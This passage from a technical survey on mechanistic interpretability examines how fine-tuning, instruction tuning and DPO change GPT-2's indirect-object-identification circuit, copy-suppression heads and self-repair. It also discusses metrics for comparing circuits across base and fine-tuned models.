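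Completeness is a stricter test. For every set of heads *K* in the circuit, removing *K* should affect the circuit and the full model alike, so the quantity

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. Suppose training built a second route to "Mary" alongside the old one. The old circuit would still look faithful. Removing its name movers would then ruin the circuit but hardly affect the assistant, which could use the new route. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so nobody can check them all. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole kinds of heads, and a greedy search for the worst case. Random sets were enough to expose the simpler circuit as incomplete, but the greedy search found large discrepancies in both.

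Minimality checks for unnecessary heads. For each head *v* there should be some set *K* for which

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. A backup name mover, for example, may do little until *K* includes the main name movers. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, every head changed the result by at least 1% of the full logit difference. In an assistant, this test could identify heads from the old circuit that no longer do anything. Prakash and colleagues use a version that keeps only heads whose removal lowers performance. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, that version would discard L10H7 even if its copy suppression were fully intact.

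### Finding a circuit from scratch

In activation patching, a researcher replaces a component's output, or what passes along one connection, with its value from another run. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its components, and patching each of them separately is slow. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, propose an approximation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). For the IOI task it works as follows:

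1. Pair each sentence with a corrupted copy in which a third name replaces the second "John", so that "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely.
2. Run the model on both and record how each component's output differs between them.
3. Blend the two sentences' embeddings in five proportions, from one-fifth original to fully original, and run the model on each blend.
4. For each blend, compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if the input to a given component changed slightly. The loss here is the negative of the logit difference.
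5. For each edge, average the five gradients at the receiving component and multiply by the difference in the sending component's output.
6. Build a circuit from the edges with the largest scores, ignoring their signs, and measure its faithfulness.

For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, with *m* = 5 blends, the score is

$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right)$$

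where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sending component's outputs on the original and corrupted sentences, and *z* and *z′* are the two sentences' embeddings. The older method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses only the gradient at the original sentence. If the loss happens to be flat there, EAP gives the edge a score near zero, even when replacing its value completely would change the answer. The blends make this less likely.

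The approximation has had mixed results on IOI. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits built from exact patching quickly reached a faithfulness above 0.8 in GPT-2 small, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. Mueller and colleagues used the same model and task but their own prompts and scoring, and found the three methods almost equally good. Averaged over circuit sizes, the distance from *f* = 1 was 0.02 for exact patching, 0.03 for EAP and EAP-IG, and 0.75 for random circuits. EAP's distance rose to 0.29 when it used average outputs instead of outputs from corrupted sentences. Part of that rise occurred because the final evaluation used corrupted sentences throughout. Still, a researcher who used one kind of ablation on the base model and another on the assistant could easily mistake the difference for an effect of training.

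Ignoring the signs in step 6 is essential when testing for copy suppression. Hanna and colleagues point out that choosing the edges with the highest signed scores would produce a better-performing circuit but discard components with negative effects. L10H7 could then be missing from the assistant's circuit only because of how the researcher selected edges.

### Comparing two circuits

The simplest comparison is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads or edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

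$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common, but values in between need a baseline. Two random sets of 26 heads from GPT-2 small's 144 share 4.7 heads on average, which gives an index of about 0.10. Hanna and colleagues use a hypergeometric test, which gives the probability of sharing at least as many components as observed by chance. Circuits for unrelated tasks can still overlap more than chance predicts, because some components take part in almost every task. In their comparison, such circuits had an index of about 0.25 for heads and MLPs, and often between 0.05 and 0.15 for edges. If the base model's IOI circuit and the assistant's had an index of 0.3 for heads and MLPs, they would be little more alike than circuits for two unrelated tasks.

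Moderate overlap between two circuits is weak evidence of whether one can perform the other's task. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a thing's category, as in "diamonds, and other gems", had an overlap index of 0.58. The category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit achieved only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains the difference. Base and post-trained circuits can also differ in size, so running each circuit in both models is worthwhile.

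A second measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the edges by importance. With *n* edges, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between edge *i*'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, calculate the rank correlation within a single model, between circuits found on two random samples that each contain a fifth of the data. They call the average "circuit stability". This gives a ceiling for comparisons between models. If two samples in the base model correlate at only 0.8, a correlation of 0.8 between the base model and the assistant is no evidence of change. Hanna and colleagues note a weakness of rank correlation when it covers all edges. Most of the ranking consists of edges that hardly matter to the task, and their order is mostly noise.

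Chen and colleagues also define circuit distance, which adds up the absolute changes in all the edges' effects:

$$\mathrm{CD}=\sum_{e}\left|I_{\text{before}}(e)-I_{\text{after}}(e)\right|$$

Here $I(e)$ is the absolute change in the model's output from patching edge *e*. They use the measure to quantify how far a mechanism migrates to other components, and interpret a large distance with high stability as a sign that the mechanism has moved. A small example with invented numbers shows how this interpretation can be wrong. Eight edges are available, and the base model uses four of them. For simplicity, their effects are additive.

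| | Base model | Effects doubled | Job moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of edges A, B, C, D | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Effects of edges E, F, G, H | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Total effect | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Jaccard index with base | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rank correlation with base | 1 | 1 | −0.86 |
| Circuit distance from base | 0 | 10 | 20 |

In the doubled case, the same four edges do the same job in the same proportions, but each effect is twice as large. Overlap and rank correlation both stay at 1, but the circuit distance equals the base model's entire effect. If the effects had quadrupled, the distance would be 30, which is larger than if the circuit had moved entirely to new edges. A large circuit distance can therefore result from stronger effects on the same edges.

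The last column shows the reverse problem. The total effect is the same as in the base model, so a test of outputs would find no difference, although none of the original edges still has any effect. Faithfulness does detect the move, because the old circuit would score zero in this model.

Chen and colleagues divide the distance by the largest range of effects they observe, so that tasks with different logit scales are comparable. Dividing by the same number for both models doesn't help distinguish the doubled case from the moved one, because it shrinks both distances equally. Dividing each model's effects by that model's own total before comparing them works better, because the distance is then 0 for the doubled case and 2, the maximum, for the moved one. The total is still worth reporting separately, since it shows how much the circuit has strengthened.

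Both versions use the absolute values of the effects, so neither can detect a change of sign. If post-training turned a head that lowers the logit difference by 2 into one that raises it by 2, that head would add nothing to the distance, even though this would be the most important change for a copy-suppression head.

### Moving parts between models

Cross-model activation patching, which Prakash and colleagues introduced, runs two models on the same prompt and replaces a component's output in one with the same component's output in the other, whereas ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts. If a name mover's output from the assistant improves the base model's answer, that output contains something useful that the base model's own version lacks. A failed transplant is harder to interpret, because the head may no longer perform its function or the two models may encode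 the same information differently. Prakash and colleagues note that the models' encodings might not have been compatible. The direction also matters. Du and colleagues found that transplants of simple facts worked better in one direction than the other, so it is best to try both.

Successfully transplanting a head's output doesn't show where the improvement started, because the output depends on the head's attention weights, its OV part and the residual stream it reads, and copying it brings over the effects of all three. Copying only the head's weights shows what the trained head would do with the recipient's residual stream. Dahiya and Blondin did this in Pythia by moving a finished suppressing head into an earlier checkpoint.

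Copying only a head's attention pattern from the base model into the assistant helps separate changes in where the head attends from changes in what it does with the information it reads there. Suppose L10H7 no longer suppresses "Mary" in the assistant. If copying the pattern restores the suppression, the OV part still works and the head was attending elsewhere. If not, the next candidates are the OV part and the information the head reads at "Mary".

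### Reading what a head copies from its weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, present a method called MAPS that doesn't require running the model at all. For each head it forms the matrix

$$M=E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

where *E* is the embedding matrix, $W_{VO}$ the head's OV part and *U* the unembedding. McDougall and colleagues computed a similar matrix for L10H7, but *M* starts from the raw embedding and has a row, not a column, for each token the head might attend to. To test for a particular function, the researcher makes a list $D_R$ of pairs of a source token *s* and a target token *t*, and counts how often the target is among the *k* highest entries in the source's row:

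$$\phi_R(M)=\frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R}\mathbf{1}\!\left[t\in\mathrm{top}_k(m_s)\right]$$

For name copying, each pair is a name and itself, and *k* is 1 for GPT-2 models. Elhelo and Geva count a head as performing the function if its score is at least 15%. To test for suppression, they look at the lowest entries in the row instead of the highest.

In Llama 3.1 8B, heads' name-copying scores had a correlation of 0.95 with how often the heads promoted the name when the model ran on short prompts. In a test of causation, switching off the heads with the highest scores cut accuracy on name-copying prompts from 100% to 24% but didn't reduce accuracy on other tasks. Switching off random heads made no difference.

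For GPT-2 small, the output of the first MLP is a better starting point than the raw embedding, and Wang and colleagues use it in their copy score. When they reversed the sign of the OV matrix, the negative name movers copied the name 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

MAPS needs no prompts, so an assistant's scores do not depend on whether a chat format surrounds its inputs. But MAPS examines only the OV part of a head, so a suppressing head with a perfect score would keep it even after the head stopped attending to names. Comparing MAPS scores before and after post-training can establish that a head is still able to copy or suppress, but a test on real text is needed to establish that the head still does so.

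### Self-repair and the size of an ablation

Self-repair, which can hide a head's importance under ablation, also occurs outside GPT-2 small. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it across several model families and sizes on ordinary training text. It didn't fully restore the head's effect, varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes overcorrected. Part of it came from the final normalization step, which rescales the whole residual stream just before the unembedding. If post-training changed how self-repair works, removing an unchanged head could have a different effect in the assistant than in the base model.

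Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair is mostly not a reaction to damage. They argue that some later components always counteract an earlier signal in proportion to its strength, and that ablation only removes the signal they were counteracting. Deleting a head gives a single measurement, which can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, so they varied the signal gradually.

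Their IOI test on GPT-2 small used 300 pairs of sentences that differ only in having the two names exchanged. They controlled the outputs of two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, by a dose λ. If *a* is a name mover's normal activation on a sentence and *a′* its activation on the partner sentence, they set it to

$$a(\lambda)=\frac{a+a'}{2}+\lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the name mover alone, 0 removes the difference between the two names, and −1 gives it the partner's activation. At each dose they measured how much a later head *r* contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

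$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ is negative if the head opposes the name movers more strongly when their signal is stronger.

Ten heads of the published circuit are in layers 10 and 11, where the change can reach them. Seven of them fitted the line with reliable negative slopes. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, −0.886, which was seven times that of the next head. Two backup name movers barely responded. The remaining head, L11H10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues controlled L10H7 together with the name movers. This fits the earlier finding that L11H10 adjusts when L10H7 changes.

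The lines also predicted the results at doses of ½ and −½, which the fit had not used. Because those doses lie between the fitted ones, this shows that the response is smooth but can't rule out a slight curve. The separation from heads that the change cannot reach also depends on the measurements at a dose of 1. Without them, one unreachable head would have passed the test and two of the seven would have failed. The result for L10H7 is much stronger than the general law.

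Mean ablation controlled the dose poorly. The median dose was close to 0 for both name movers, as intended, but 40% of the sentence pairs for L9H6 and 8% for L9H9 received a dose outside the range from −1 to 1, where the linear relationship no longer holds. The dose depends on how much a head's activation differs between the two names, which post-training could change, so the same ablation could be a stronger intervention in one model than in the other. The slope for L10H7 would be a better way to compare how strongly it opposes the name movers across models, but Ahmad and colleagues measured it only in GPT-2 small itself.

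Most of their paper concerns a different task, judging statements true or false, in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found components that push against the main signal there too, and the base versions showed the same response. This suggests the opposition predates instruction tuning, at least on that task. However, they gave the instruction-tuned models plain text without a chat format, so the comparison doesn't cover how people normally use them.

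### Prompts and formats

Even within one base model, a circuit's score depends on the wording of the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness scores for IOI circuits that EAP found in GPT-2, each with 5% of the edges. A circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences scored only 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 when filler was added, and −0.62 on a version with three people. A circuit found on sentences with filler scored 0.18 on them and 0.33 on the ordinary sentences. Both circuits scored poorly even on the sentences they were found on, so these results are weak evidence about the better map of 26 heads. They do show that faithfulness can drop a lot from one set of prompts to another without any training in between.

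The way a test counts correct answers also affects the result. When Mueller and colleagues let models complete IOI sentences freely, GPT-2 small gave the right name 92% of the time and the much larger Llama 3.1 8B did so 71% of the time. A model can give "Mary" a higher probability than "John" and still start its answer with another word, which is especially likely for an assistant trained to reply in full sentences. The logit difference avoids this problem because it compares only the two names.

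Chat format can also change the result, so testing the base model on plain text and the assistant in chat format mixes two changes. A base model can process chat-formatted text even if it has never been trained on it, so both models can be tested on both formats. The four tests show whether a head behaves differently because of its training, because of the format, or only when the two are combined.

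## Controlled experiments on small models

A researcher working with a small model can train it further herself, choose the exact training data, and map the circuit again afterwards. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) did this for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*. Their experiment seems to be the most detailed on how further training affects the circuit's 26 heads.

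No controlled experiment appears to have put a small base model through instruction tuning and then RLHF. Chhabra and colleagues mainly used supervised training on a single task, and other researchers have applied DPO to a base model without instruction tuning it first. These experiments can show how a circuit responds to one kind of training, but an assistant's training mixes many tasks and several objectives, and few of its examples resemble the sentences about Mary and John used to test the circuit.

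### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked more generally whether fine-tuning deletes a model's existing abilities or only changes how the model uses them. They studied small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. They built some with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program directly into a transformer's weights, and trained others to count or locate letters in strings generated by an artificial grammar.

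In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model to count letters, usually *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some runs, every fine-tuning example contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could answer correctly by counting *a* as before and adding one. Models that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining seem to have done this, since they failed on strings without that pattern. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper.

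If the old ability is still there, removing the wrapper should restore it. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons made the model count *a* well again and perform worse on the new task. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal states, could still recover the number of *a*s. Retraining the models on the old task also restored the ability. This took 100 to 1,000 steps for models that had often counted *b* in pretraining and about 3,000 for those that had rarely done so. A control model that had first learned to count *b* needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*, so the models with a wrapper had only a modest head start.

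Jain and colleagues also trained language models on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. After 30 steps of training to write twists again, between 44% and 88% of their stories had a twist, compared with 31% for a control model pretrained on stories without twists. However, four of the six fine-tuned models still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before this retraining, which makes the comparison less clean.

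Fine-tuning at one hundredth of the pretraining learning rate left the old abilities largely intact. At one tenth, probes recovered the count of *a* less well in models that had rarely counted *b*. A Tracr model's attention also moved away from *a* when the training data contained no shortcut.

In GPT-2 small, fine-tuning can change heads in the middle of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit as well as the later layers. Post-training can therefore do more than add a wrapper, which would let all 26 heads in the circuit keep their original functions and alter the answer through a small change in the later layers.

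### GPT-2 small trained on IOI sentences

Chhabra and colleagues generated 6,360 IOI sentences that ended with the correct name and trained GPT-2 small on them with the ordinary next-token objective for 1 to 100 epochs. For each training length, they searched for the circuit again using Wang and colleagues' path patching procedure.

The table gives average logit differences. The top row shows Wang and colleagues' measurements of the base model. The two columns on the original circuit were calculated from the published figures.

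| Epochs | Full model | New circuit | Original circuit | Original circuit's share of full model | Size of new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.56 | – | 3.10 | 87% | – |
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 5.02 | 79% | 1.92% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 9.30 | 80% | 1.95% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 13.78 | 89% | 1.98% |
| 15 | 16.77 | 16.73 | 15.82 | 94% | 2.08% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 19.08 | 98% | 2.25% |
| 50 | 22.87 | 22.75 | 22.40 | 98% | 2.41% |
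| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 26.24 | 98% | 2.68% |

Chhabra and colleagues ran the original circuit inside each fine-tuned model but published only the absolute gap between its score and the new circuit's (2.2 after three epochs, for example). The calculation assumes that the original circuit scored lower, which fits their description of the gap as the total contribution of the new components. If the original circuit had scored higher, its share would be 119% after three epochs and 101% after 100, so the direction of the gap matters for the early epochs but hardly at all for the late ones.

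The last column is what Chhabra and colleagues call sparsity, apparently the share of the model in the circuit. It must be measured in units smaller than heads, probably connections, because 26 of 144 heads would be 18%.

On this reading, the original circuit survived and grew much stronger. Its own score rose from 3.10 to 26.24. It produced 87% of the full model's score in the base model, about 80% after three epochs, and 98% by epoch 25, even though the newly mapped circuit kept getting larger. The late additions therefore had little net effect. They may have been weak, or their effects may have cancelled out.

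Ordinary drift is unlikely to explain changes this fast. At roughly 20 tokens per sentence, three epochs come to fewer than 400,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what Pythia models train on between checkpoints.

Most of the increase is in confidence, not accuracy, because GPT-2 small already preferred the right name almost every time. A logit difference of 26.83 corresponds to odds of about 450 billion to one for the right name. Chhabra and colleagues also average the score over the fine-tuning sentences, so memorization may account for part of the later growth. Instruction tuning is unlikely to strengthen one narrow behaviour this much, which makes the results after one and three epochs more relevant than those after 100.

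### Where the added strength comes from

Chhabra and colleagues call this growth "circuit amplification". They found that the original heads performed their functions more strongly, additional heads began performing the same functions, and some backup name movers became ordinary name movers.

Chhabra and colleagues' main example of an original head that became stronger is name mover L9H9. After fine-tuning, it attended much less to "John" and had a much larger direct effect on the logit of "Mary". They also copied the attention patterns of the fine-tuned model's heads into the base model, and the circuit's heads then performed their functions better. Part of the improvement therefore comes from changes in where the heads attend. These could result from changes in a head's own QK part or from clearer signals from earlier heads. Removing groups of the original heads also changed the logit difference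 much more in the fine-tuned model than in the base model.

After three epochs, L10H10, a backup head in the base model, attended and copied like a name mover, and its direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Chhabra and colleagues reported that removing L10H10 made other heads compensate, as happens with the original name movers. This is a small case of migration, since L10H10's increase of 1.4 accounts for a minor part of the 8.0 rise in the full model's logit difference over the same three epochs.

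Self-repair, the amount by which later components compensated for the loss of L9H9, increased too. It grew roughly in line with training time until it changed abruptly. Chhabra and colleagues suspect that dropout and the growing number of backup heads are responsible. But they measured self-repair in logits, not as a share of the lost effect, so it may have increased partly because a stronger head left more to repair.

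The MLPs showed little change. No single MLP except the first contributed much to the task before or after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may still have changed the combined contribution of the later MLPs, since they matter as a group even in the base model.

The most surprising result concerns the negative name movers, which are copy-suppression heads that work against the right answer. Chhabra and colleagues trained the model only on sentences with the right answer, yet the direct effect of L11H10 against "Mary" grew, and neither head weakened or disappeared, even in the long runs. Their experiments with wrong answers suggest an explanation.

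### Training on wrong answers

Chhabra and colleagues made three altered versions of the dataset, each also with 6,360 sentences, and fine-tuned GPT-2 small on each of them.

In the name-moving version, a random name replaced the right answer, so the example sentence might end "John gave a drink to Stephanie". The best a model can do with such data is to make all names about equally likely, and after three epochs the model was close to that. For "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to", the logit of "Mary" was 21.70, followed by "Elizabeth" at 21.40 and "Melissa" at 21.34. "Mary" was still the top answer, so a test that checked only the top answer would have missed that the name movers had completely lost their ability to copy it.

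Chhabra and colleagues traced the damage to the S-inhibition heads, which now reduced the name movers' attention to both names instead of only the repeated one. According to the workshop version, the induction and previous-token heads kept their functions, but signals from the earlier heads no longer directed the S-inhibition heads only to the repeated name, "John". This change in how the S-inhibition heads used their input disabled the name movers.

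In the subject-duplication version, the repeated name was the answer, as in "John gave a drink to John". After five epochs, the average logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06, a strong preference for "John". The name movers now attended to "John" and promoted it, and the heads that had suppressed "Mary" now suppressed "John" instead. Removing the S-inhibition heads no longer had a significant effect. Most of the change occurred in heads of the original circuit, but a few other heads also changed, such as L8H11, which began to copy "John".

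The third version replaced the second "John" with a new name, as in "Tim gave a drink to Mary", and caused no significant change. Chhabra and colleagues suggest in the workshop version that corruption has to act through the name movers, which this dataset does not target. The data also does not train the model to abandon its method, because the answer is still a name from earlier in the sentence and a repeated name is never correct.

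They then retrained the two corrupted models on the correct sentences, for as many epochs as the corruption had lasted. Both models recovered, with circuits that resembled the original one, accounted for 95% and 96% of the models' performance, and were stronger than in the base model. Chhabra and colleagues call this neuroplasticity. Traces of the old circuit may have guided the recovery, as in Jain and colleagues' experiments, or training on the correct sentences may lead any model with similar weights to similar heads. Either way, one stage of post-training could disrupt a circuit and a later stage could restore it. Comparing only the base model with the finished assistant would then show no change.

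Chhabra and colleagues found a similar pattern in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years with a later year. They scored the task as the total probability of later years minus that of earlier years. Three epochs on correct examples raised the score to 95%, and the average strength with which head L9H1 wrote the starting year to the output rose from 17.31 to 36.72. Three epochs on examples with earlier years lowered the score to −97%. Many heads dropped out of the circuit, while the remaining ones worked much as before. The MLPs changed most and were the main cause of the reversal, switching from promoting later years to promoting earlier ones. Retraining brought the score back to 94%.

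### Why the suppressing heads grew

Copy suppression, as McDougall and colleagues describe it, could explain this. Fine-tuning makes the name movers predict "Mary" more strongly, so a copy-suppression head should attend more to "Mary" and lower the "Mary" logit further, even if its own weights have not changed.

In the subject-duplication experiment, the suppressing heads lowered "John" once the name movers promoted it. Copy suppression predicts this switch without any special link between the two kinds of head. Chhabra and colleagues, who found the switch surprising, suggest that the two kinds may be twins, each doing the inverse of the other. Ahmad and colleagues' dose experiments also support copy suppression, since L10H7 in the base model opposed the name movers more when their signal was stronger. Those results do not predict how much this opposition should grow in the fine-tuned models,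 where the signal is far stronger than in their tests.

Chhabra and colleagues instead point to self-repair and suggest that the suppressing heads matter to the task in ways that appear only when other heads fail. However, training rewards the predictions of the intact model, so it would strengthen a head for being useful after damage only if it included something like damage, such as dropout.

The pressure to weaken suppression also fades quickly. After one epoch, the average logit difference is 6.32, which makes "Mary" more than 500 times as likely as "John". Removing the suppression would widen that gap but barely reduce the loss from confusing the two names.

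A direct test would put the base model's weights for L10H7 and L11H10 into the fine-tuned model. If the two heads then opposed "Mary" just as strongly, the growth in their effect would be only a response to the stronger name movers. Chhabra and colleagues report no such test. They also did not repeat McDougall and colleagues' analysis on ordinary text, so it is unclear whether L10H7, after fine-tuning on IOI sentences, still keeps the model from predicting a second "love" in place of "war" in "All's fair in love and war".

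Under this explanation, suppression should increase if post-training strengthens name copying and leaves the copy-suppression heads unchanged. If suppression decreased while copying stayed as strong or became stronger, that would suggest that post-training had changed those heads or their inputs.

### Instructions and other general text

Chhabra and colleagues also mapped the circuit in four models with more varied training data. They trained one themselves for a single epoch on about 213,000 samples from TinyStories mixed with the IOI sentences. The other three were publicly available versions of GPT-2. One, GPT2-dolly, was instruction-tuned on Dolly, an open dataset of instructions and responses. The other two were trained on mathematical text and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

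| Fine-tuning data | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit's share | Size of circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.56 | 3.10 | 87% | – |
| TinyStories and IOI sentences | 13.51 | 13.19 | 97.6% | 1.92% |
| Dolly instructions | 5.39 | 5.28 | 98% | 1.95% |
| Mathematical text | 4.50 | 4.36 | 96.8% | 1.95% |
| WikiText | 3.46 | 3.46 | 100% | 1.92% |

GPT2-dolly is the closest example here to an instruction-tuned GPT-2 small. Its logit difference is 51% higher than the base model's, and its circuit is about the same size as the circuits of models fine-tuned on IOI for one or three epochs. Training on instruction data therefore did not destroy the IOI behaviour and may have strengthened it.

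Chhabra and colleagues treat all four models as evidence that amplification generalizes, but the WikiText model's logit difference is slightly lower than the base model's. Because WikiText is ordinary text, this model serves as a control for the effect of further training itself. The control is rough, since the publicly available models come from different developers and may differ in learning rate and length of training as well as in data. One model per dataset is too few to attribute GPT2-dolly's higher score to instructions with any confidence.

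For GPT2-dolly, Chhabra and colleagues report only the totals in the table. They do not list its heads, run the original circuit inside it or measure its suppression separately, and they describe no tests in an instruction format. A higher logit difference could come from stronger copying or weaker suppression. In the base model's isolated circuit, removing both suppressing heads raises the logit difference by about 0.97, roughly half the 1.83 gap between GPT2-dolly and the base model. The result is therefore compatible with copy suppression that grew, stayed the same or largely disappeared. Measuring the direct effects of L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT2-dolly would help settle this, and would be easy in a model this small.

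### DPO on GPT-2 medium

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied preference training instead. They applied DPO to the base GPT-2 medium model, without an SFT stage, to make its output less toxic. The dataset had 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, each with one toxic and one nontoxic continuation, and training converged after about 6,000 pairs.

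They concentrated on the MLPs. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i g(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here *x* is the residual stream and *g* is the activation function. The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron *i* responds to *x*, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the stream. Some value vectors raise the logits of insults and swear words. To find them, Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognize toxic comments and selected the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's direction.

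On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, DPO reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic value vectors hardly changed. All the model's parameters, including the attention heads, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values, where 1 means identical direction. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, away from the regions where the toxic neurons respond. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic components rather than removing them. To check this, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten to make the neurons respond more strongly, and the toxicity score went back up to 0.458.

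Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) revised part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a follow-up that Lee co-wrote. To test how much of DPO's effect comes from lowering the toxic neurons' activations, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons in each base model to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced only 24% of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, and between 2% and 17% in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

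Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved the output away from toxicity, and the rest moved it towards toxicity. When Yang and colleagues transferred the shifts of all the neurons that reduced toxicity, the toxicity score fell further than it did under DPO in GPT-2 medium and Mistral 7B, and not quite as far in the other two models. The toxic neurons remained in place, as Lee and colleagues had found, but bypassing them explains less than half of the change.

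These results suggest that comparing weights alone may not show whether copy suppression survives DPO. The main suppressing head in GPT-2 medium, L19H1, could keep almost the same weights and still behave differently, because small shifts in earlier layers could change what it attends to. If it stopped suppressing, fairly small changes might bring the suppression back, as with the toxic neurons.

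Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty, by discouraging large changes to individual weights, may explain why their result differs from the localized wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. Neither experiment tests this. The penalty constrains weights only indirectly, and the two studies also differ in model, task and training data. Chhabra and colleagues' supervised training had no KL penalty, yet it changed heads in the middle of the IOI circuit as well as near the output, so the absence of a penalty evidently does not confine changes to the last layers.

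Lee and colleagues released their models, and Merullo and colleagues mapped the IOI circuit in the same base model, GPT-2 medium. Running IOI sentences through the model before and after this DPO training would therefore be an easy first test of whether copy suppression survives preference training, although training against toxic text puts little pressure on how the model handles names.

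## Comparisons of released base and fine-tuned models

Many developers publish a base model together with versions that they or others have trained further, so researchers can compare a circuit before and after training without training anything themselves. These models are larger than GPT-2 small, and their training is much closer to what real assistants receive than fine-tuning on a few thousand IOI sentences is. However, researchers can't control what the training changed. None of the comparisons below uses the IOI sentences or measures copy suppression directly, but several involve heads that, like name movers, copy a word or an answer from earlier in the prompt.

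### Which object is in the box

Prakash and colleagues made one of the earliest comparisons of this kind, between the base model Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, and Goat-7B was fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic using LoRA. They trained the third model, FLoat-7B, themselves on the same arithmetic data, updating all its weights.

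In the entity tracking task, a prompt places seven objects in seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". The correct answer is "apple", and choosing one of the objects at random would be right one time in seven. The object comes before its box in the list but after it in the question, so the model can't answer by finding the same phrase earlier and continuing it. As in the IOI task, the last step is to copy a word from the prompt, but here there is no repeated name to exclude.

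Using path patching, Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B, counting a head again if it acts at more than one token position. It works in four steps:

1. At the first mention of Box F, 5 "structure reader" heads gather information about that part of the list.
2. At the second mention, 20 "position detector" heads pick this information up.
3. At the last token, 7 "position transmitter" heads fetch it from there.
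4. Also at the last token, 40 "value fetcher" heads use it to find "apple" and copy it.

The middle two groups pass along mostly the object's place in the list. Prakash and colleagues showed this by taking these heads' outputs from a second prompt with different boxes and objects and inserting them into the first. The model then tended to name the first prompt's object that was in the same place as the second prompt's answer. The transmitters therefore resemble the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which also direct the attention of copying heads mainly by position. Adding unrelated text at the start of the prompt did not disturb the position signal much, but adding another object and box did.

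Prakash and colleagues then ran the unaltered 72-head circuit in each fine-tuned model. They also searched for new circuits in the two arithmetic models and ran those in all four models. The table gives the share of 500 prompts that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Full model | Llama-7B's circuit | Goat-7B's circuit | FLoat-7B's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (base) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
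| Vicuna-7B (conversations) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Goat-7B (arithmetic, LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FLoat-7B (arithmetic, all weights) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The base model's circuit reproduced 97% of Vicuna's accuracy, 89% of Goat's and 88% of FLoat's. Random circuits of the same size scored between 0.00 and 0.01, so guessing does not inflate these ratios.

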